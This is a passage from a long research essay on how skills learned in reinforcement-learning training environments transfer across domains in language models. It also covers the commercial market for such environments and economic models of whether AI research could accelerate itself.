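Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested transfer in more directions. Their dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do). They took 3,000 problems from each domain and used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on one domain at a time.

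Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after practice in almost any domain, but they improved much less on logic, simulation and table tasks unless they practised those directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so any reasoning practice brought out what they had already learned. The researchers did not measure what was in the pretraining text, and the results with random rewards suggest that some of the gains in mathematics did not require useful practice.

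Training in other domains raised models' scores on a domain's easy tests but did little for their scores on its hard ones. Transfer was therefore weakest on unfamiliar domains and hard problems, where developers most want it. For those, the view that training environments drive progress has to depend on developers building many environments.

Training on many domains together did not seem to cause interference. A model trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Keeping only the harder mathematics problems raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on a test of simple programming from 82.3 to 73.1.

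### From games to mathematics

Games let models practise without questions or answers written by people. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which is a betting game with three cards. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

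| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

Self-play did better than imitation here too. It also did better than training against a fixed opponent, which the model learned to exploit, leaving it little more to learn. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random, so meaningless rewards do not explain the gain in this case.

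Kuhn poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points, although it has only three cards and contains almost no mathematics. Liu and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as considering each case in turn. They found these habits in its mathematical solutions, but that does not prove the habits came from the games. The untrained base model may also have improved simply by learning to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer.

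The results on unfamiliar games point to the same problem. The poker model won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a dice game about when to stop rolling, against the models trained on the other two games. The researchers took this as a sign that poker had taught it about probability. But against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three specialised models won between 97% and 99% of their games, while the untrained model won 0.2%. Most of what the three models had gained was apparently common to all three training games.

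SPIRAL also depended on the learning algorithm. The first player in a game often has an advantage, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that game and player position. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. The games could teach useful habits only with a suitable algorithm, so this is another gain that would have to be credited partly to environments and partly to research.

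### Learning to use a computer

Most of these experiments involve answering in text. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models inside a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer with a command line and a file editor. The models answered ordinary questions about documents such as encyclopaedia articles, stories and news. The researchers put the documents in files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find and read the right files before writing its answer to another file.

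As a control, they trained a second copy on the same tasks with the same reward, but in text only, with no computer. They then tested both copies in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, reading long documents and following instructions. These are the averages over the six areas.

| Model and test | Before | RL in text | RL in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with a computer | 26.1 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
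| Qwen3-4B, text only | 29.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, with a computer | 34.5 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, text only | 28.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |

The smaller model gained most, because having a computer initially made it perform worse. Before training, it took almost 24 turns per task and rarely did anything useful with them; after training, it took seven. Its mathematics score with a computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3, although it had not trained on mathematics. Before training, it had scored 46.0 with text alone. The final score was only 7.3 points higher than that, so most of the 20.8-point gain came from the computer no longer making it perform worse.

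The larger model already used the sandbox well. Nearly all of its gain was in reading long documents, the test most like its training, where its score rose from 23.9 to 36.1. When working with a computer, it became slightly worse at biomedicine and at following instructions.

Some of what the smaller model learned carried over to text. Even without a computer, it used nearly twice as many phrases that indicate checking, such as "let's verify". But its average score in text rose by only 1.6 points, so much of the extra checking may not have changed its answers.

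Cheng, Huang and colleagues also varied the training tasks. In each case they trained Qwen3-4B in the sandbox and tested it with a computer.

| Training tasks | Average over the six subjects | Fixing software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software engineering | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Mathematics | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| Documents given in the prompt | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| Documents stored as files | 36.1 | 12.8 |

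The last two rows use the same documents and questions. Making the model search for the documents added 4.7 points on the six subjects, so an environment's design can matter even when its content stays the same. But searching reduced the gain in fixing bugs, and no single environment was best for everything.

Training on software engineering barely improved the model's performance in the other subjects. If this held for larger models, environments made from code repositories, which are the easiest to build, would also be among those whose training transfers least. But the result comes from one small model that could solve few of the software tasks before training, so it may have had too few successes to learn much.

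### Longer tasks and new combinations

In a simple kind of longer task, the answer to one problem becomes part of the next. A two-part problem might be to find the number of primes below 20, then the number of ways to choose two people from a group of that size. There are eight such primes, so the final answer is 28. A three-part problem would use 28 in another question.

*Composition-RL* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary problems with models trained on two-part ones, and tests both on three-part problems.

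| Model size | Ordinary training | Two-part training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training models to combine two steps clearly helped them combine three, but training them on the steps separately is less reliable. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL greatly improved models at individual mathematical skills but often failed to improve them at problems combining two of those skills. It gave no improvement on problems combining greatest common divisors and polynomial roots. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

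How well a model handles a long task depends on the task's structure as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train models on the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on, using arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at expressions nested on the right, such as 50 − (4 × (9 − (6 ÷ 2))), where the model has to write the first operation before it has worked out a result that operation depends on.

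These tasks all take minutes at most, and it is clear from the start what each part requires. A week-long project also involves deciding what the parts are and noticing when the plan has failed.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

The positive results may all reflect abilities the models already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher before RL than after it, with 128 attempts per problem.

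Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The untrained models also gave reasonable probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that RL helped the models find existing solutions more efficiently but sometimes made them lose rare ones. Imitating a stronger teacher, by contrast, could add new solutions.

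A later result agrees with them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 grade-school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterward. Before RL, the model could already solve each of the 29 within 64 attempts.

If this were true of RL in general, environments would be less valuable than the environment account implies, because pretraining would set the limit on a model's ability. Greater reliability can still be very valuable. A user who can't check the answers gains nothing from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. Reliability also determines which long tasks a model can finish. On a task with 100 steps that must all succeed, a model with 90% reliability per step would have less than a 1% chance of finishing even once in 256 attempts. At 99%, it would have a 37% chance of finishing on the first attempt. A test of whole tasks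 would then show a new ability, even though the model could already do each step.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found direct evidence against the general claim. They reproduced Yue's result with their 7-billion-weight model on a mathematics competition, where the untrained model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. But their trained 32-billion-weight model kept its lead over its untrained version at every number of attempts they tried. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, both sizes solved problems that their untrained versions did not. The pass@k curves also shifted with sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's attempts vary, so pass@k is not a fixed limit on ability.

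Another reply came from the ProRL team, who built the model that Zeng and colleagues started from. They argued that prolonged RL makes some problems solvable that the original model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. In an extreme example from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a Qwen3 model solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after RL in stages. The stages matter because a model that always fails gets no signal from a simple pass-or-fail reward.

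Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed that lack of signal. They sampled each problem 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability, showed the model worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RL. They did this three times with each of five models. Ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 in mathematics by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the new method raised it by 9.8. This shows that a few examples can be enough to get RL started on problems that were out of reach, but not that RL can expand a model's abilities alone, because the worked solutions came from a teacher.

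None of these studies could rule out that the solution was in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything in its training data. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters. For example, "ae" might become "c" and "bc" might become "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

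Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts and none from the two hardest levels. After RL, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at applying single rules, then began to combine them after about 5,000 rounds. By about 12,500 rounds, it used combined steps more often than single ones. By the end, most of its combined steps were shortcuts it had found earlier.

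Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate only its own successful attempts. That copy improved faster at first, then stopped improving. It learned many invalid shortcuts because it imitated every step of a successful attempt, even the invalid ones. RL compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discouraged steps that were more common in the failures. This suggests that the algorithm, as well as the environment, helps determine whether a model learns a sound new method.

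The untrained model failed partly because of the token limit, and with more tokens it might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. RL added shortcuts built by combining rules the model already had. Whether these count as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but people also learn mathematics largely by turning several steps into one. When Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, RL again produced shortcuts that the original model rarely found in 1,024 attempts. These shortcuts also worked with new variable names and for a pattern that training had never required.

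### Which skills transfer, and in which models

Across these experiments, ways of working transferred better than subject knowledge. Writing out reasoning, checking it, using files and feeding one result into the next step are useful for almost any task, and a model can learn them in a single environment. Training on poker could not have taught a model chemistry, and training on mathematics did little to improve performance on logic puzzles. A model also needs to learn general habits only once, which would explain why transfer looks so large in models that have had little training after pretraining.

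SPIRAL's results for other models fit this explanation. Its games added 10.5 points to Qwen3-4B-Base, but only 2.0 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and 1.4 to a DeepSeek model already trained to reason. Frontier models have had far more of both kinds of training, so adding another simple reasoning environment would probably produce less transfer in them than these papers report for base models.

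But Zeng and colleagues clearly improved a model that had stopped benefiting from its old problems, so a trained model can still gain from different practice. Larger models may also gain more from RL because they occasionally succeed on harder tasks, which gives RL something to reinforce. That would fit the results of Cheng, Hao and colleagues for their two model sizes. The larger Composition-RL models gained less than the smaller ones, but they started from higher scores.

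The mechanisms found in these experiments are therefore more likely to hold for the largest models than the sizes of the effects are. For example, a large model learns as little as a small one from a group of attempts that all fail. Narrow imitation probably also damages large models, although developers can reduce the damage by mixing in other data. But the number of points that training in one domain adds to scores in another depends on what the model has already learned. Most of the models trained in these experiments came from the Qwen family, which is an unusual test subject because of how it responds to random rewards. The largest model whose weights researchers trained had 32 billion parameters, and none of the models practised on tasks that would take a person days.

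## What frontier models and spending on environments show about transfer

Outsiders can't train copies of a frontier model on different tasks and compare them, as researchers do with small models. They have to judge how widely its skills transfer by looking at what the laboratories buy and how the finished model performs.

### The argument from spending

At the end of 2025, AI labs were buying environments in which models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thought this was hard to reconcile with the belief that human-level AI was close. He argued that there is no point in teaching models each program in advance if they will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't.

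The same purchases support an argument about transfer:

1. Laboratories buy thousands of environments for narrow jobs.
2. If reasoning transferred freely, a model that had practised on code and mathematics could already do those jobs, and the purchases would be a waste of money.
3. Laboratories know what their models can do and would not waste money on this scale.
4. Transfer must therefore be weak.

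Laboratories can test whether practice on one task helps with another, and although they keep the results secret, their purchases of environments should reflect them. But these purchases don't show that transfer is weak, because laboratories could still have reason to buy environments if transfer were substantial but incomplete. How much we can infer from the purchases depends on what they cost and which environments the laboratories choose.

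### The market for environments

In January 2026 Epoch AI published an FAQ by Barber and Denain on the market for training environments, drawing on answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A single task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The Information had reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

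*RL Environments and RL for Science*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in the same month, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers, while OpenAI used fewer but spent more on data overall. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, for its agent to practise on. Demand for code was so high that SemiAnalysis believed buyers were acquiring defunct start-ups just to get their private repositories.

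Training has grown since then. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the number of environments used in agentic RL at about a million and estimates that, on balance, RL now takes more compute than pretraining. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, so RL took at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

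A count of environments doesn't show how many AI systems built. A million environments at $200 each would cost $200 million, well within the budget that Anthropic discussed, but SWE-Universe generated more than 800,000 automatically from public code alone. The share built by AI probably varies by subject. SemiAnalysis expected that laboratories were already converting code repositories automatically, but in January people still wrote most rubrics, the scoring guides for work that a simple program can't check. Automation also produced a lot of useless environments. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that sellers commonly had AI write copies of websites that were too buggy to train on.

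### Why buy narrow environments if skills transfer?

These sums are small compared with the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. The $1 billion Anthropic discussed is about 5% of that, although Anthropic was the smaller company. Two hundred copied websites would cost $4 million, or about 0.02% of the projected compute spending, and a lab can reuse them for later models.

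At such prices, narrow practice can be worth buying even if transfer is strong. Suppose general training makes a model 85% reliable at each step of filing an expense report, and practice in a copy of the real software raises this to 95%. The chance of completing ten steps without an error then rises from about 20% to about 60%. Most of the skill in this example comes from transfer, but customers may pay only for the more reliable version. Companies train capable new accountants on their own software for much the same reason.

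Buying many environments may also be how a laboratory obtains transfer. The trillions of tokens used in pretraining don't prove that models can't generalise from text, since the variety of that text is a large part of why they can. Barber and Denain quote Karpathy, who thinks models developed strategies resembling reasoning because they trained on a wide range of checkable tasks. The controlled experiments with small models also found that practice in more environments improved results in unseen ones.

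Laboratories mainly buy environments for work that customers pay for, as one would expect if transfer were weak. If they wanted variety for its own sake, one would expect them to buy a few environments from each of many fields, including fields that earn nothing. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories care about what is valuable and measurable, and expected office work, such as updating customer records, to grow fastest. But SemiAnalysis also saw rising spending on photography, music and design, and reported that laboratories wanted breadth as well as quantity. One would expect this mixture if transfer helps but does not fully teach valuable skills.

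Buyers' preferences among tasks are more direct evidence about transfer. A founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher at a newer laboratory wanted tasks that share skills instead of unrelated ones. These preferences make sense only if buyers expect some transfer and think its extent depends on the task.

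Laboratories also train models to imitate successful attempts collected from environments, often during mid-training. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to be more interested in this than in RL. Imitation transferred less well than RL in the controlled experiments, so a laboratory that relies on imitation might need many environments even if RL transfers widely.

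The way developers combine skills somewhat supports the sceptics. Lambert describes a recipe, used for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among others, in which developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then train one final model to learn from all of them. If skills transferred readily between domains, developers would need specialists less. But separate training also lets several teams work at once without disturbing each other's results, which would be useful even if skills transferred well.

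### How Patel changed his mind

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still considers current models narrow, and points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. In 2025 he saw narrow training as a sign that human-like learning was not close, but he now thinks that models with a narrow talent for AI research could produce general successors.

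Like Forethought, he argues that learning algorithms apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also works for predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use these models in many other fields.

Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that this takes data and environments. Patel answers that some good measures don't depend on any particular training method. Examples include how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

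Patel also argues that machine-learning researchers with no other expertise made most of the improvements in data, through better filtering and synthetic text. His evidence comes from pretraining, and the market for environments looks different. A founder told Barber and Denain that subject knowledge and skilled prompting matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks, and laboratories were hiring doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to help. Patel's claim would hold for RL only if models learn to do this work or better learning algorithms make most of it unnecessary.

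### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which looks like a sign of broad transfer. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different types.

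Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* investigates why. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. A single sum captured about half of the variation. Science, mathematics and programming tests all had positive and fairly similar weights in this sum.

The post describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers do separate work on each because customers want them all.

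Suppose a company releases one model a year for five years. Over that time, one team raises the models' tax law scores from 10 to 50, and another uses separate data to raise their chemistry scores from 20 to 60. Both tests rank the five models in the same order, giving a correlation of 1, even though learning one subject didn't help with the other. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. The models with METR time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Targeted training on many subjects could therefore explain the whole general factor.

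The differences left after removing the general factor are more informative. Models scored high on the next component if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats the pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world because the component was only borderline significant. The subject scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, mentioned earlier, show that leading models still had different strengths in September 2026.

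### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

Success in a field far from a model's training would be stronger evidence of transfer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding to five targets. Biologists usually use specialised models for this work.

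凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model designed a small protein to attach to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor in the immune system. The model first suggested ways the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and chemical building blocks that would support the interaction. In the laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models supplied the sequences and selected candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a 19% success rate in a separate experiment.

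The results varied a good deal by target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successes were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. In a second experiment, the models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. In computer tests of building a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The models were still weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence.

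Targeted training could explain at least part of this. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a series of models optimised for biology, including protein engineering, so it has people working on such tasks, though this doesn't show that it trained GPT-6 on them. Computer tests of protein designs would be convenient graders for RL because they score designs without laboratory work. OpenAI also acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for new designs that bind in the laboratory, although the model had probably read about other proteins that bind the same targets.

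らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that its models' written reasoning and code suggest they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology to design proteins. Applying skills from several subjects to a problem in another would be a useful kind of transfer. But the reasoning would probably look much the same if the model had practised protein design directly. OpenAI could distinguish the two by repeating the test with a copy of the model that had no biology tasks in its RL training.

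### Unfamiliar pictures and games

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. The task required zooming in on pictures, reasoning about what they showed and running calculations, all of which o3 had learned to do.

GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently models learn to solve new environments. On its release page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Practice on thousands of similar environments could explain the result. If it does, and the test's environments were new to the model, then the practice transferred to them, as one would expect if wide coverage produces transfer.

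### Faster progress where programs can check the answers

Models have nevertheless improved fastest where programs can check their answers. This was already true of OpenAI's o1. Two years later, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes the same pattern. AI has made remarkable progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but does not seem close to transforming law, architecture or sales in the same way.

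Lee's explanation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. The company Figure trained a robot to walk with years of simulated practice collected in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustments. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn in simulation because the hammer, unlike a floor, moves while the robot uses it. A small error in the simulated friction can teach the robot a grip that fails with a real hammer.

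Programming, like walking, can be simulated accurately because a programming language follows the same rules in training as at work. The same is true of mathematics, where a proof that passes the checker Lean in training is likely to convince mathematicians too. Most office work involves other people, who are much harder to simulate than simple objects such as hammers. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption in other professions that many people expect in 2027 or 2028.

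Results on well-defined office tasks fit this explanation. OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations and supplies the documents needed for each task. By January 2026, experts had judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's on about 71% of the tasks. Yet when stronger models later tried Epoch AI's own work, they fell short of the standard it sets for employees. The two tests used different tasks and judges, so the sim-to-real gap may account for only part of the difference.

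AI progress in a profession can also be slow for reasons unrelated to skill. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents from its website, so even an excellent shopping agent could not work there. Faster progress on checkable tasks shows that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is small. To measure transfer, we would need to know how good models would be at legal work if they had never been trained on programming or mathematics.

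### What three researchers made of RL's success

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed these questions in September with three people who train models: John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten.

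They agreed that RL had worked better than most people expected a year earlier, but emphasised different reasons. Millidge thinks people underestimated mid-training. According to an account of the discussion published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, he estimates that synthetic reasoning data take a model about 80% of the way to its final level before RL begins. The model then has less to learn from RL, which gives a clearer signal than imitation because it covers only whether the answer was right.

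If Millidge's estimate is correct, environments could account for more or less progress than RL's direct contribution suggests, depending on how much of the mid-training data consists of successful attempts in environments.

O'Neill compared learning a task to a phase change, in which the success rate can jump from 0.5% to 90%. If a model practises 50 tasks and its success rate on each jumps at a different time, every jump raises the average by only 1.8 points, so progress looks smooth even if the tasks have nothing in common. But O'Neill also attributed some progress to generalisation to longer tasks, which does require transfer. Laboratories don't seem to have relied completely on such generalisation, since Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing interest in environments with long tasks.

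Schulman stressed how hard transfer is to predict. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people felt that predicting the next token would not produce intelligence, because the interesting parts of a text contribute so little to the total error. The method worked, and he regards transfer from checkable tasks to less checkable ones as another success that nobody had good reason to expect. But he sees it as a drawback that models trained with RL keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories.

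Patel asked what technical obstacle could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge suggested a persistent sim-to-real gap, in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment but still has limited effect elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely, because RL already generalises in practice. Schulman said he sees a milder version with each new model. People are amazed at first, but after about a month the model starts to seem stupid, and its poor judgement or inability to check its own work becomes the bottleneck.

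Their forecasts of when AI could work as a remote employee on month-long projects also show how much they expect transfer to achieve. O'Neill said about a year if the job's software has good programming interfaces, and two years if the AI has to use a browser. Schulman also expected a usable version in about a year, though it would be much better at some tasks than others. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many rare small tasks. Even after AI surpasses the best experts in most fields, he expects progress in other fields to lag because nobody has used the compute to train models in them.

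## Whether either process can accelerate itself

Schulman's and Millidge's forecasts could prove too slow if each gain in AI makes the next one come sooner. Both AI research and environment building could have this effect, because a better model can do more of the work that produces its successor. But improvements usually get harder to find, which can cancel out the help from better models.

### The condition for acceleration

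Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a standard economic model of innovation to AI. Let A be software efficiency, the product of all the compute multipliers found so far, and let R be the amount of research. In a simple version of the model,

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate of efficiency. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a third unless research increases.

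Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, as it is when λ = 1 and β = 0.6.

This version assumes that thinking is the only input, but research also needs chips for experiments, and a fixed stock may limit how many ideas a laboratory can test. If labour has weight a and experiment compute has weight 1 − a, R rises only as A^a, and the condition for acceleration becomes aλ > β. The table uses the same λ and β and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

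| Weight of labour (a) | aλ − β | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Half the original | 7 years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 times the original | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 0.4 | 16 times the original | 1.9 years |

In the first row, progress slows even though AI does all the research. Automating research is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion, contrary to what Good assumed. In the second row, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the formula gives infinite efficiency in just under four years. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the exponents must change at some point, but the formula doesn't determine when.

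The value of λ matters as much as the weight of labour. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argues that difficulties in dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results may hold back even millions of virtual researchers. If these difficulties lowered λ to 0.5, growth would slow even if experiments needed no chips.

### What the estimates give

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio λ ÷ β from past growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. They put both at about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1. At that ratio, research has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

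They use the ECI to measure how much more research a better model brings. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points, so research has to triple over those seven points, or grow by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

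The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

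The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure, the ratio is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% is enough for acceleration. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the ratio. In a note about the model, two METR researchers who helped create it call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

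An earlier estimate by Forethought made an explosion look more likely. Forethought found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, and concluded that the feedback would overcome diminishing returns. But it measured effort by the number of human researchers. Experiment compute was also growing, and if it produced some of the progress, researchers contributed less than the comparison suggests.

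How much experiments limit progress is just as hard to establish. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to fit two versions of a model in which labour can partly replace compute. The two versions gave divergent results. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

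Epoch AI concludes that the debate needs experiments, because the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would produce 1.4 times as much progress, aλ is about 0.5, and if it would produce 1.7 times as much, aλ is about 0.8.

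Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold for long. A kernel that already runs at half the chip's limit can get at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, following several researchers who say that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. Such agents would produce a burst of progress and then run out of easy improvements. But better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips. This loop is slower, but it relieves the chip shortage that could stop the faster one.

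### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Another way to estimate the strength of the loop is to start from METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast. Cotra uses this finding to infer how much faster the company's researchers must be working.

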